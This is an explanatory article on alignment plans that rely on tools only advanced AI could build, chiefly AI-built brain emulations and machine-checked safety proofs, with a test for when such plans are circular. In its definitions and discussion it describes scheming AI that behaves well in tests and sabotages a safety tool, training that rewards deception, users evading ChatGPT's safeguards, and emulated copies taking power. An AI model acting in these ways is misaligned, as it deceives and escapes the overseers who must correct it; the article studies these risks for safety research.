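# Alignment plans that depend on technology only advanced AI could build

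## What it means for an alignment plan to depend on AGI

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody can check it. Some alignment plans depend on a tool that people cannot yet build, such as a computer emulation of a human brain, a mathematical proof about a very large system, or a complete account of what happens inside a neural network. Supporters expect advanced AI to do all or most of the work of building the tool, which would then help make still more advanced AI safe. Critics reply that these plans are circular, because people want the tool when they have no grounds to trust the AI that would build it.

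Alignment is hard partly because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT and GPT-4, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that earn high ratings. The method depends on raters who understand what they are rating, as *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, an essay on OpenAI's safety plans in the GPT-4 period, points out. When raters can't understand a model's work, a high rating shows only that the work looked good to them, and training can reward deception.

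Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Usage varies, and OpenAI's research pages describe it as "a system that can solve human-level problems", which is a less demanding standard. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Most of the plans would use something like AGI as a workforce to make superintelligence safe. They focus on superintelligence because once an AI can outthink everyone who might correct it, a mistake in its aims may be permanent.

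An AI is scheming when it covertly pursues a goal of its own while appearing to cooperate. A scheming model has a reason to behave well in tests, so good test results do not rule scheming out. An untrustworthy helper is therefore worse than an incompetent one. A schemer asked to build a safety tool might deliberately build one that misses the problems that matter most.

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. A lab could copy such a model and run it fast, and supporters expect it to keep the values of the person it came from. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement, called the specification. A small program called a proof checker can confirm each step, whoever wrote the proof. Interpretability is the study of how neural networks work internally. It would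 count as mature once it could reliably show what goals a frontier model is pursuing.

### Insight, labour and time

People who call a tool "only feasible after AGI" may mean that it needs ideas people can't come up with, that it needs more skilled work than people can supply, or only that it will take longer to build than AGI will. These claims are easy to confuse, but the problems they describe have different remedies.

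A general method for aligning superintelligence is the usual example of a tool that may require more insight than humans have. Leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hold a strong version of this view. In MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, quoted in Joe Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), two of them conclude that people are not yet clever enough to work on technical alignment and should leave it alone for now. They propose first making people cleverer, for instance through uploading (another word for brain emulation), and having those people work out alignment. So a plan that needs more insight than people now have could get it from AGI, but also from other minds better than present human ones.

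Formal verification fits the labour claim better. People already know how to prove things about programs, but they lack enough expert time to do it for all the software that matters, and a large AI workforce might supply that time. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, had a similar shortage in mind when he spoke of automated researchers doing "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week".

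*Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* applies Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, to that ambition. Suppose AI does a fraction *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. The whole job then goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 90% multiplies it by 10, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. A thousand years of research in one week is a speed-up of 52,000, which requires AI to do about 99.998% of the work. In the essay's more modest case, AI writes whole papers that would each take a person 100 hours, and people spend an hour reading and judging each one. That hour of checking limits the speed-up to 100, or roughly two years of research a week.

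Brain emulation is the natural example of a tool that might arrive late. Carlsmith says only that developing it "might take a long time", so a pause in AI development could well be necessary in the meantime. Supporters of brain emulation don't have to believe that building it takes superhuman intelligence.

If a plan depends on AGI only because the technology would otherwise arrive too late, a long enough pause would remove the problem. A pause would ease a shortage of labour by giving researchers more years, but it would do little about a shortage of insight unless people used those years to become more capable themselves. Whether the plan is circular also depends on which kind of dependence is meant. If people build brain emulations themselves during a pause, the plan isn't circular because they don't have to trust an AI to build them, though they do have to bring about the pause. Asking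 AI to build the emulations sooner would again raise the question of whether that AI can be trusted.

### A test for circularity

The objection can take a form precise enough to apply to any of the plans:

1. The plan needs a tool, *T*.
2. Building *T* takes AI of capability level *L*.
3. Using AI of level *L* safely takes some property, *S*.
4. The plan is circular if only *T* can supply *S*.

Suppose a company wants interpretability tools mature enough to show whether its models are scheming, but developing them requires AI as good as a skilled scientist. The company can use that AI safely only if the AI is not scheming or could do no harm if it were. If the company can't establish either of these without the finished tools, it cannot safely use the AI to build them.

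*Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem and compares it with starting a car. An engine's pistons have to move to compress the fuel, and the fuel has to burn to move the pistons, so a small electric motor starts the cycle. The comparison shows that a circular dependence can be overcome if something outside the loop can take the first step, but it does not show that such a thing exists for alignment.

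Whether a plan is circular depends mostly on the word "only" in the fourth line. Few tools are the only conceivable source of a safety property, so a supporter can nearly always name another source, and the dispute becomes whether that source is good enough at level *L*. Whether the plan is circular also depends on facts about AI training, so logic alone can't settle it. Carlsmith distinguishes the "problem profile", meaning the technical facts set by nature, from a civilisation's competence at dealing with them. How readily ordinary training produces schemers is part of the problem profile. If it hardly ever produces them at level *L*, *S* is easy to achieve and the plan is not circular, but the same plan could be circular if training often produces schemers that hide well.

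A plan can also pass the test without making alignment any easier. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* argues that an automated alignment researcher, an AI agent that carries out alignment research with little human help, is worth building only if it is easier to align than superintelligence. If both are equally hard to align, the plan leaves people with two hard alignment problems instead of one.

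### Four possible ways out

One answer is to check the output instead of trusting the AI that produced it. A proof checker is the clearest example, because it accepts or rejects a proof based only on its steps, whatever the AI's motives. This weakens the third line of the test, because if people can catch bad work, *S* need not include the AI's good intentions. This approach depends on checking being much easier than producing, which is true of formal proofs but much less obviously true of a theory about a model's motives.

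Another approach is to lower *L* by using weaker or narrower AI. OpenAI's early alignment plan proposed systems below human level in general but at or above it in useful fields such as mathematics. Carlsmith mentions a narrow "scientist AI" that would help people reach brain emulation. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* was sceptical about how much this approach would help. It guessed that AI short of AGI might double researchers' productivity but do little more, partly because alignment draws on philosophy, mathematics, machine learning and economics together. It also suggested stopping at human level and running many copies, instead of building one much cleverer system.

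Bootstrapping lets each generation of AI help make the next one safe. Developers would align a weak research model with existing methods, ask it for better ones, use those to align a somewhat stronger model, and repeat. People would do most of the work early on and move towards supervision later. No single step has to go all the way from today's models to superintelligence, so each generation needs only enough of *S* for its own level. However, an error passed from one generation to the next would be serious, and the plan needs reliable evidence about alignment at every step.

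People could also take good values from a source other than AI training. Emulation is the main proposal of this kind, since a faithful copy of a person should have that person's motives. So Carlsmith classes accurate emulations as enhanced human labour, even though they run on computers, and classes copies too rough to preserve human values as AI labour. This proposal covers only the work done once emulations exist. If AI has to build them, people still need one of the other solutions for that AI.

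### Where the tools sit among other paths to safety

Carlsmith's essay also relates these plans to the rest of AI safety. He describes each developer as having a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range. People use risk evaluation to determine where the frontier and the range are. Capability restraint, which means deliberately slowing or stopping the development of more capable AI, holds the frontier back when it would otherwise leave the range. Superintelligence becomes safe to build only when safety progress has brought it within the range. Until then, people need enough restraint and good enough risk evaluation to avoid building it.

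Humans and AI can both contribute to all of these. AI could look for new training methods (safety progress), test models for dangerous abilities (risk evaluation), or design ways of monitoring an agreement to slow down (capability restraint). The human contributors include ordinary researchers and, perhaps later, enhanced ones.

Carlsmith describes the tools as "waystations", intermediate goals that would make the rest of the route easier. Emulation would add a new kind of labour. Formal verification and interpretability would mainly add to safety progress, and interpretability would also help with risk evaluation. Other waystations include a global pause and the automated alignment researcher, and different groups pursue them in different orders. MIRI's leaders favour a pause followed by human enhancement. OpenAI's former Superalignment team aimed to build a roughly human-level automated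 researcher and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. Carlsmith adds that a plan must also cover what happens after a waystation is reached. A group that achieved brain emulation, for example, would still have to say what the emulations should do next.

Carlsmith's follow-up essay, *AI for AI safety*, describes the main disagreement. He wants to use AI labour on all the security factors without waiting for people to make a radical advance in alignment. His opponents, including Leahy and colleagues, think AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe until that advance happens. Leahy and colleagues call the strategy of improving alignment step by step with AI's help "an ordering error". Carlsmith replies that developers will use AI to make AI more capable in any case. If safety research relies on human effort alone, the frontier will probably move beyond the safety range unless governments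 or companies impose a great deal of restraint. This is a strong reason to want AI's help, but it is not evidence that the help will be trustworthy.

### "After AGI" in late 2026

Much of this literature assumes that humans do the research before AGI arrives and AI does it afterwards, which no longer describes the leading companies well. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. By September, Anthropic was also saying that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026). That month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, although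 running time is a poor measure of what the agents achieved.

There is some outside evidence that AI assistance speeds up AI development. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed staff. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

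None of this amounts to AGI as defined above. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, and over half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models). Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to a report in *Our latest work*.

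Because AI's abilities are this uneven, the level *L* in the circularity test is better set separately for each tool, and even for each part of the work on a tool. Carlsmith noted in 2025 that AI was already doing some alignment work, such as labelling neurons for interpretability researchers and monitoring other models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. The harder parts may need much more capable systems, which people also have the most reason to distrust. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that it could work on alignment too. The company also writes that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI could develop its own successors without people.

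## The case for having AI build brain emulations first

In the emulation plan, AI does the neuroscience and engineering, and emulated people do the alignment research. Developers would use a limited AI to finish the emulation technology. They would then scan people they trust and run many copies of them at high speed to work out how to make superintelligence safe. In the meantime, everyone would have to hold off on building more capable AI.

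The plan's main attraction is that an emulation should have the values of the person it copies, so nobody has to define those values or teach them through examples and rewards. If a person's concern for others depends on how their brain works, a copy accurate enough to think as they do should have that concern too. Colleagues may also have watched the person handle power, temptation and bad news for decades, whereas nobody has observed a new AI for that long.

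*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about a proposal by David Dalrymple (known as davidad), compares uploading with OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher. An upload might plausibly come with a better guarantee of alignment than a language model because it started out as a human being.

Even if the argument is right, an emulation would have only the values of the person scanned, and people have done terrible things with ordinary human values. Emulation would also increase the speed and number of researchers more directly than their insight. A thousand fast copies of a good researcher could do centuries of that researcher's work, but if alignment needs ideas beyond any present human, someone would have to make the copies smarter, which would put the copied values at risk.

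### How the proposal developed

Well before the detailed plan, the vast majority of workshop participants polled informally at the 2009 Singularity Summit believed that emulation would allow a safer transition to AGI. Salamon reports the poll in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* and suggests that people could prepare for emulations by using what psychologists already know about humans, both to choose whom to copy and to design institutions for the copies to work in.

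In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon imagines an arms race in which one side is four years ahead, as the United States once was with the atomic bomb. If the leader gets emulations first and can run them at a thousand times human speed, those four years become four thousand years of working time, which the emulations could spend on safety. Faster computers would also speed up the emulations, so hardware would seem to them to improve more slowly, and they could keep better track of the AI programs they were experimenting with.

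Salamon did not think a world of emulations would last, because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it sooner. She asked whether an emulation stage would still improve the odds of a good outcome, and thought it probably would. She was least sure that anyone could make emulation come first, since better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI. She also raised the possibility of getting emulations from a partially controlled AGI and then using them to build a more sophisticated AGI.

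Nick Bostrom was less enthusiastic about the idea in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that developing emulations first means surviving two transitions, one to emulations and a later one to AI, so a fair comparison has to include the dangers of both. He also worried that the research would lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a person, and which he considered the least safe route. He thought the case for promoting emulation was strongest for someone very pessimistic about controlling AI and not too worried about these other dangers. Having AI build the emulations adds a stage before both transitions, because people must first get safely through the period in which they use that AI.

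A proposal on Arbital, a website with many articles on alignment by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, is meant to make that first stage easier. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system that carries out human orders of limited scope, each achievable with bounded effort and resources. The alternative is a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own initiative. A task AGI might be easier to make safe partly because it can ask its user questions before and during the work, although it first has to notice that an order is ambiguous. Related Arbital material lists uploading humans and running them at speeds closer to an AI's among the decisive uses of such a system. At this stage, the builders would only need an AI they could trust with one large engineering project, rather than with the future.

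In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith suggests "AI for whole brain emulation" as an alternative if automated alignment research fails or isn't enough. Other ways of enhancing human researchers, such as brain-computer interfaces, still depend on biological brains, which are slow and hard to multiply. Emulation is the only form of enhanced human labour he knows of that avoids both limits, and using AI to develop it could also make the transition fast. Carlsmith supports "suitably ethical and cautious" work on this but thinks it unwise to rely on, because most versions would still need significant restraint in AI development.

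### From a living brain to a running copy

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to match the original's outputs, while an emulation also has to reproduce the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of biological detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer would find the memory or report that it wasn't there.

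The scan destroys the brain. After the person's death, technicians fix the tissue chemically, remove it, and cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick. Electron microscopes photograph each section in enough detail to show the synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. Expansion microscopy is an alternative that uses a gel to swell the tissue until light microscopes can see the same structures. This method can also label particular proteins, which electron microscopy mostly misses.

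Next, software aligns the images and follows each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first complete worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so even at $100 each, reconstructing them all would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

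A wiring map doesn't show what each cell does with the signals it receives, so researchers also record activity in living brains and stimulate or silence particular neurons to see how the others respond. They use these recordings to set the numbers in a model and later to test it. Calcium imaging, which tracks activity through fluorescent indicators, now covers nearly all of a larval zebrafish's brain and about a million neurons in the mouse cortex. Voltage imaging can pick out single electrical spikes but reaches only tens of thousands of neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet recorded more than 90% of any organism's neurons at once at single-spike resolution. They expect recording to lag far behind mapping for the foreseeable future, so anyone emulating a large brain would have to infer much of what its cells do from their structure and chemistry, which nobody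 yet knows how to do reliably.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical analysis from 2026, distinguishes how a neuron responds from how it changes. Responses take milliseconds, and neuroscientists understand them fairly well. Learning alters synapses over minutes or hours, and over days the brain grows new connections and prunes old ones. To learn how neurons change, researchers would have to watch the same synapses over that time in an intact brain, but the sharpest imaging methods destroy the tissue. Most existing models therefore keep the connections fixed. A copy of a person with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not do alignment research because it could not learn anything.

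Once engineers have the map and the rules, they can run the model on a computer. In the simplest models, each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. More detailed models track the flow of ions through the cell's membrane. Engineers have run networks with as many simplified neurons as a human brain. One such simulation in 2024 used 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs) and ran at about 1/120 of real time. The model also needs a real or virtual body to provide sensory input and carry out its movements. Researchers can then compare its behaviour with the original's, and a mismatch may show them which measurements they still lack.

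### Which steps AI can speed up

Tracing neurons is the easiest part of brain emulation to hand over to AI. When experts checked a computer's reconstruction of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, they spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting it. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that this bottleneck will disappear after AGI. AI could also design better experiments and write more efficient simulations. If molecular simulations became good enough, they might replace many of the experiments needed to learn how neurons change.

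The laboratory steps are harder to shorten. Chemical preparation takes several weeks however good the planning is, and neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature. Researchers would want to scan and emulate at least one mouse first, because scanning destroys the brain and a human scan that missed a crucial molecule could not be repeated. More equipment would speed up the imaging. Expansion microscopy could scan a human brain in a year with about 16,000 microscopes and between 1,000 and 2,000 laboratory staff, but this assumes faster optics that nobody has yet combined with the necessary sample preparation. Scanning the same brain with current electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years. According to the analysis, emulations would probably arrive at least a year after AGI.

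The plan uses AI for a lot of work that people can inspect piece by piece, such as tracing neurons and predicting how cells respond. It is less clear that anyone could tell whether the finished emulation was faithful. AI can't remove the need for laboratories, money and volunteers, which is a small benefit here because a limited AI would have to work through a large, visible human project.

### What existed in late 2026

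In September 2026, an international consortium published the complete connectome of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. It contains 166,700 neurons, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), and is the first to keep a fly's brain joined to its nerve cord through an intact neck. Researchers can therefore follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. AI did much of the tracing, but the reconstruction still took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, or about half an hour per neuron, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours.

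A map of this kind is far from an emulation. Researchers mapped the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, nearly four decades ago, but no one has faithfully emulated the whole animal. The most advanced simulation crawls realistically but cannot learn.

The best-known attempt to use a connectome is a virtual fly from the startup Eon Systems. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team joined an existing model of about 140,000 fly neurons to an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Sugar or dust in the virtual world activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, then the program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body and turns it into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". The body then moves, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

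Eon's technical account of its virtual fly is more modest than its chief executive's announcement that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". According to the company, plasticity and learning are "largely missing", so the virtual fly lacks the mechanisms for forming lasting memories. Hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger are largely missing too. The team also chose many of the links between brain activity and movement by hand.

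Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* mainly criticises how Eon's simulated fly controls its body. Controllers trained beforehand produce the walking and grooming, and the brain model only selects which one to use. A script with rules like "if dust, groom" could have produced much the same video. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into coordinated leg movements, and Eon's model includes none of them. The new male connectome maps that wiring, so a future version could try to simulate it. The simulated fly is useful as a test bed, but its lifelike behaviour is poor evidence that the brain model works like a fly's brain.

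Stanford University is taking a different approach with people. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the university's neuroscientists plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 volunteers over five years and train an AI model on it. Powerful magnetic resonance imaging will locate brain activity to within millimetres, and wearable magnetic sensors will time it to the millisecond. Both methods are harmless to the volunteers but cannot resolve individual neurons. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes the goal as a predictive model of the human brain for research and medicine. By the definitions above, such a model would be a simulation, however well it predicted. The project does not aim to copy any particular volunteer.

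Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. AI has not yet built an emulation of even a worm, so the plan depends on AI-assisted neuroscience improving greatly.

### Partial emulations could speed up dangerous AI

Some critics think that working towards emulation is harmful even though a finished emulation would be valuable. Before researchers can emulate a whole person, they will produce partial emulations, such as an accurate model of a small piece of cortex or of how one kind of neuron learns. AI companies could take whatever makes human brains so capable and build it into their own systems, without what makes people humane. Copying something useful from a brain is much easier than copying a trustworthy person, so a project that stalls halfway may leave the world with more powerful AI and no emulated people. *Superintelligence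 Reading Group 3*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book, makes the similar point that an AI built on only a few key insights about brains might be very unlike a human.

Secrecy offers limited protection. The project would have to prevent leaks for years, even as staff changed, and outsiders might learn a lot just from hearing that a method worked.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes this objection at length. One commenter on the essay mostly agrees but makes an exception for whole-brain connectomics, and is especially enthusiastic about certain projects in that field. A wiring map shows which cells connect to which, and researchers can make one without working out the brain's learning algorithm, the part an AI company would most want. On this view, wiring maps alone carry little of the risk. This is a good reason to keep funding fly and mouse maps, but it supports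 the emulation plan as a whole less strongly, because a copy that can do research also needs the learning rules, and somebody will eventually have to work them out.

It is also unclear how much AI companies would gain from emulation research. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on it before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day, since neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI progress. That figure is a rough estimate of the average effect of spending. The critics are worried about the unusual project that finds something important, which could have a large effect even if the average is low.

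The objection is somewhat weaker if AI builds the emulations after AGI arrives, because developers will already have very capable systems that didn't depend on insights from the brain. But the plan also requires developers to limit those systems while AI builds the emulations. They would find this harder if a partial emulation revealed an easy way to build better AI.

### Filling the gaps with machine learning

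Since nobody can record everything a human brain does, developers of an emulation would be tempted to train a model to fill in what is missing. They might know the wiring and guess at the learning rules, then adjust the guesses until the copy talked and solved problems like the original. Each adjustment weakens the claim that the values were copied, because training rewards the right outputs, and many mechanisms can produce those, including some that no human brain contains. The result could closely resemble the person for half a minute and then drift over weeks as its artificial learning rules took effect. Developers would again have to judge a trained system by its behaviour, which they had hoped emulation would let them avoid.

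Small errors in an emulation could matter a great deal. Antidepressants change how people process emotion, sedatives such as benzodiazepines make it harder to form memories, and a single variation in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. A copy with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore be coherent but differ from the original, much as long-term drug use can change a person. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* says it is quite possible that uploading would produce someone "effectively drunk or insane".

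The objection applies more to some uses of machine learning than to others. Software that traces neurons through a stack of images records structure that is visible in them, so people can check its work. A model that predicts a cell's behaviour from its shape and proteins has to infer more, but researchers can test it on cells whose activity they have recorded. The problem arises when training fills in something that nobody has measured in any brain and the only check is whether the whole emulation seems right.

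The project at Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute rests on the ambitious hypothesis that a model required to match both kinds of scan and the volunteers' behaviour will reconstruct brain activity in finer detail than the scanners recorded, with detail rivalling that of invasive recordings. This may well work for predicting how brains respond, but for alignment, someone would also have to show that the model had recovered the brain's actual mechanisms.

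Supporters can reply that researchers could start with animals. Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies to find out which biological details a faithful emulation needs. If emulations of several species behaved like the originals in new situations and kept learning like them, there would be good reason to trust the method. No such emulation exists yet, so the claim that a copy would keep the original's values depends on unproven technology. A cruder copy would have to be shown to be trustworthy in the same way as any other AI.

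### Copies that drift or take power

Even a perfectly accurate copy would be in a situation no human has faced. It could duplicate itself, edit its own mind and live through years while its former colleagues lived through months. Salamon pointed out that a single group of identical copies might take over, by out-competing everyone else or by hacking. Competition could also weaken human values if employers preferred copies altered to work harder and care about fewer things.

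Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, suggests that with abundant computing power, emulations might multiply extremely quickly and create still more capable successors. It would therefore be reassuring if the first ones in wide use were mentally stable, humane and loyal to the existing order or to humanity, but incremental progress may not produce stable ones first. Shulman asks whether people could then use untrustworthy emulations to make trustworthy ones, which raises the circularity problem again, with an emulation in place of the AI.

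People would have some unusual ways of controlling emulations. They could choose carefully whom to emulate, test a copy in many situations, and restart it from a saved state if it began to change. They could also give different copies narrow roles and have them check one another. In a discussion of *A world of competing human emulations*, one participant suggests that regulators could forbid reckless modifications, or that the emulations could work out for themselves how to improve safely. The participant also says that their own values have changed over the past ten years. Such drift, though tolerable in a colleague, might not be tolerable in a very powerful copy that lives through a century of subjective time.

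The computing power that emulations need would slow both the hoped-for research and the feared takeover, at least at first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one emulation would occupy between 10,000 and 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mostly because the state of every synapse has to fit in memory. At its central figure of 20,000 chips, running an emulation for an hour would cost about $40,000. One per cent of the AI computing power forecast for the end of 2027 would support about 50 emulations. Keeping the chips in step would limit each one to about five times human speed. At that speed, Salamon's four-year lead would amount to 20 years of working time instead of 4,000.

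Fifty tireless experts with 20 years to think would still be useful, but they would compete with AI systems that cost far less to run. According to the analysis, a copied human would also not necessarily be more trustworthy than an AI system, because researchers can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain and will have tested the model far more. A trained copying process might make emulations cheaper by compressing them into smaller networks, but that would again raise doubts about whether the values survive. The remaining case for emulation is strongest if governments have halted more advanced AI, because expensive copies of trusted people would no longer have to compete with it.

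### The treatment of the copies

If a mind depends on the pattern of activity in a brain and not on living tissue, an accurate emulation would be conscious and could suffer. Not everyone accepts this, but the emulation plan makes it hard to dismiss, because its supporters want copies faithful enough to share a person's concern for others. It would be odd to rely on that concern while assuming that nothing that happens to the copies matters.

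The most obvious worry is that engineers would presumably make many damaged copies before a healthy one, and some of the damaged copies might be confused or in pain and unable to say so. Even a healthy copy would wake up without a body, working on an emergency, in a machine that other people could switch off. Compressing an emulation into a network that needs less compute could mean making the emulation live through years of experience just to generate training data.

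Several of the safety measures described above would be wrong to use on a person. Restarting a copy whenever its opinions change erases part of its life. Salamon compared testing and retesting copies for carefully controlled roles to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison under constant surveillance, and acknowledged that moral objections might prevent such testing. The more rights the copies have, the less control anyone has over them, and that control was supposed to help make them safe.

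Consent helps up to a point. A volunteer could agree in advance to the scan, the work and the restarts, and each copy would remember having agreed. But a copy might change its mind, and the agreement would be worth little if nobody let it stop. Developers could promise to pause copies instead of deleting them, to let them refuse work, and to give them a decent life afterwards. With only a few dozen copies, each costing $40,000 an hour, those promises would be expensive to keep. Developers would also have to accept that a copy of a trusted researcher might decline to work on alignment at all.

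## The case for machine-written safety proofs

The proof plan would let people use the work of an AI they don't trust, whereas the emulation plan requires them to trust a copy of someone they already trust. The AI writes a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, and people run the proof through a checker they wrote themselves. A scheming AI gains nothing by submitting a false proof, because the checker will reject it.

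*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) sets out the most ambitious version. It divides the work into four steps: discovering the algorithms and knowledge a system needs, specifying what it must do, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. People would keep control of the specification, with AI's help, and AI would do most of the rest. The result would be proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification, and special hardware would refuse to run anything else. Tegmark and Omohundro would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the chips that run AI and the factories that make them.

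In "Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI", Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that only systems with machine-checked proofs of safety can guarantee control of AGI. Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states, so if some safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AGI may find that way. This shows that a truly safe system has a proof of its safety, but the proof might be impossible to find or far too long to write down, so a system without a known proof may still be safe.

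*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of plans. Dalrymple, then at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is the davidad of the uploading proposal. In the paper, a guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output. A verifier then works out how far the AI satisfies the specification, assuming that the world model is right. The verifier can produce either a proof or a firm upper limit on the probability of harm, and nobody has to understand how the AI works.

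Each part can be more or less rigorous. The weakest explicit world model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Better ones are causal models that human experts have fully audited, and the most rigorous are simplifications of physics that someone has proved sound. Specifications range from an English sentence that another AI interprets to a specification that "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". A single system can combine a strict model of its own sensors with a looser one of the people around it.

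Dalrymple and colleagues want safety guarantees because testers can try only some of the situations a system will meet. ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

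### Why checking a proof is so much easier than finding one

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A formal proof usually has so many steps that only a computer can check them. Most of the recent results rely on Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

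Suppose we want to prove that a controller will never let a tank of oil exceed 100 degrees. The controller reads the temperature once a minute. If the reading is 90 or below, it turns the heater on for the next minute, and otherwise it turns the heater off. The world model has three rules. A minute of heating warms the oil by at most 5 degrees. The heating element stays hot for a while, so the oil may warm by up to 3 degrees in the first minute after the heater goes off. After that, the oil doesn't get any warmer while the heater stays off. The oil starts cold, with the heater off.

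One way to prove that the oil stays at or below 100 degrees is to prove a stronger claim, that it is at 95 or below just after a minute of heating and at 98 or below at every other reading. Assuming only that the oil is at or below 100 now is not enough to show that it still will be a minute later. If it were at 99 just after a minute of heating, the heater would go off but the oil could still reach 102. The controller never lets the oil get into that state, but the proof has to rule it out, and the stronger claim does.

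The claim is true at the start, and there are three cases to check:

1. The reading is 90 or below. The heater comes on, and the oil reaches at most 95.
2. The reading is above 90 just after a minute of heating. By the claim the oil is at 95 or below, so with the heater off it reaches at most 98.
3. The reading is above 90 and the heater was already off. The oil doesn't rise, so it stays at 98 or below.

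The claim therefore remains true minute after minute, and the oil never passes 98. Testing could not establish that, because every test has to stop. The hard part was thinking of the numbers 95 and 98. Once those are written down, the checker has only a little arithmetic to do. If someone claimed instead that the oil never passes 96, the checker would reject the claim at the second case.

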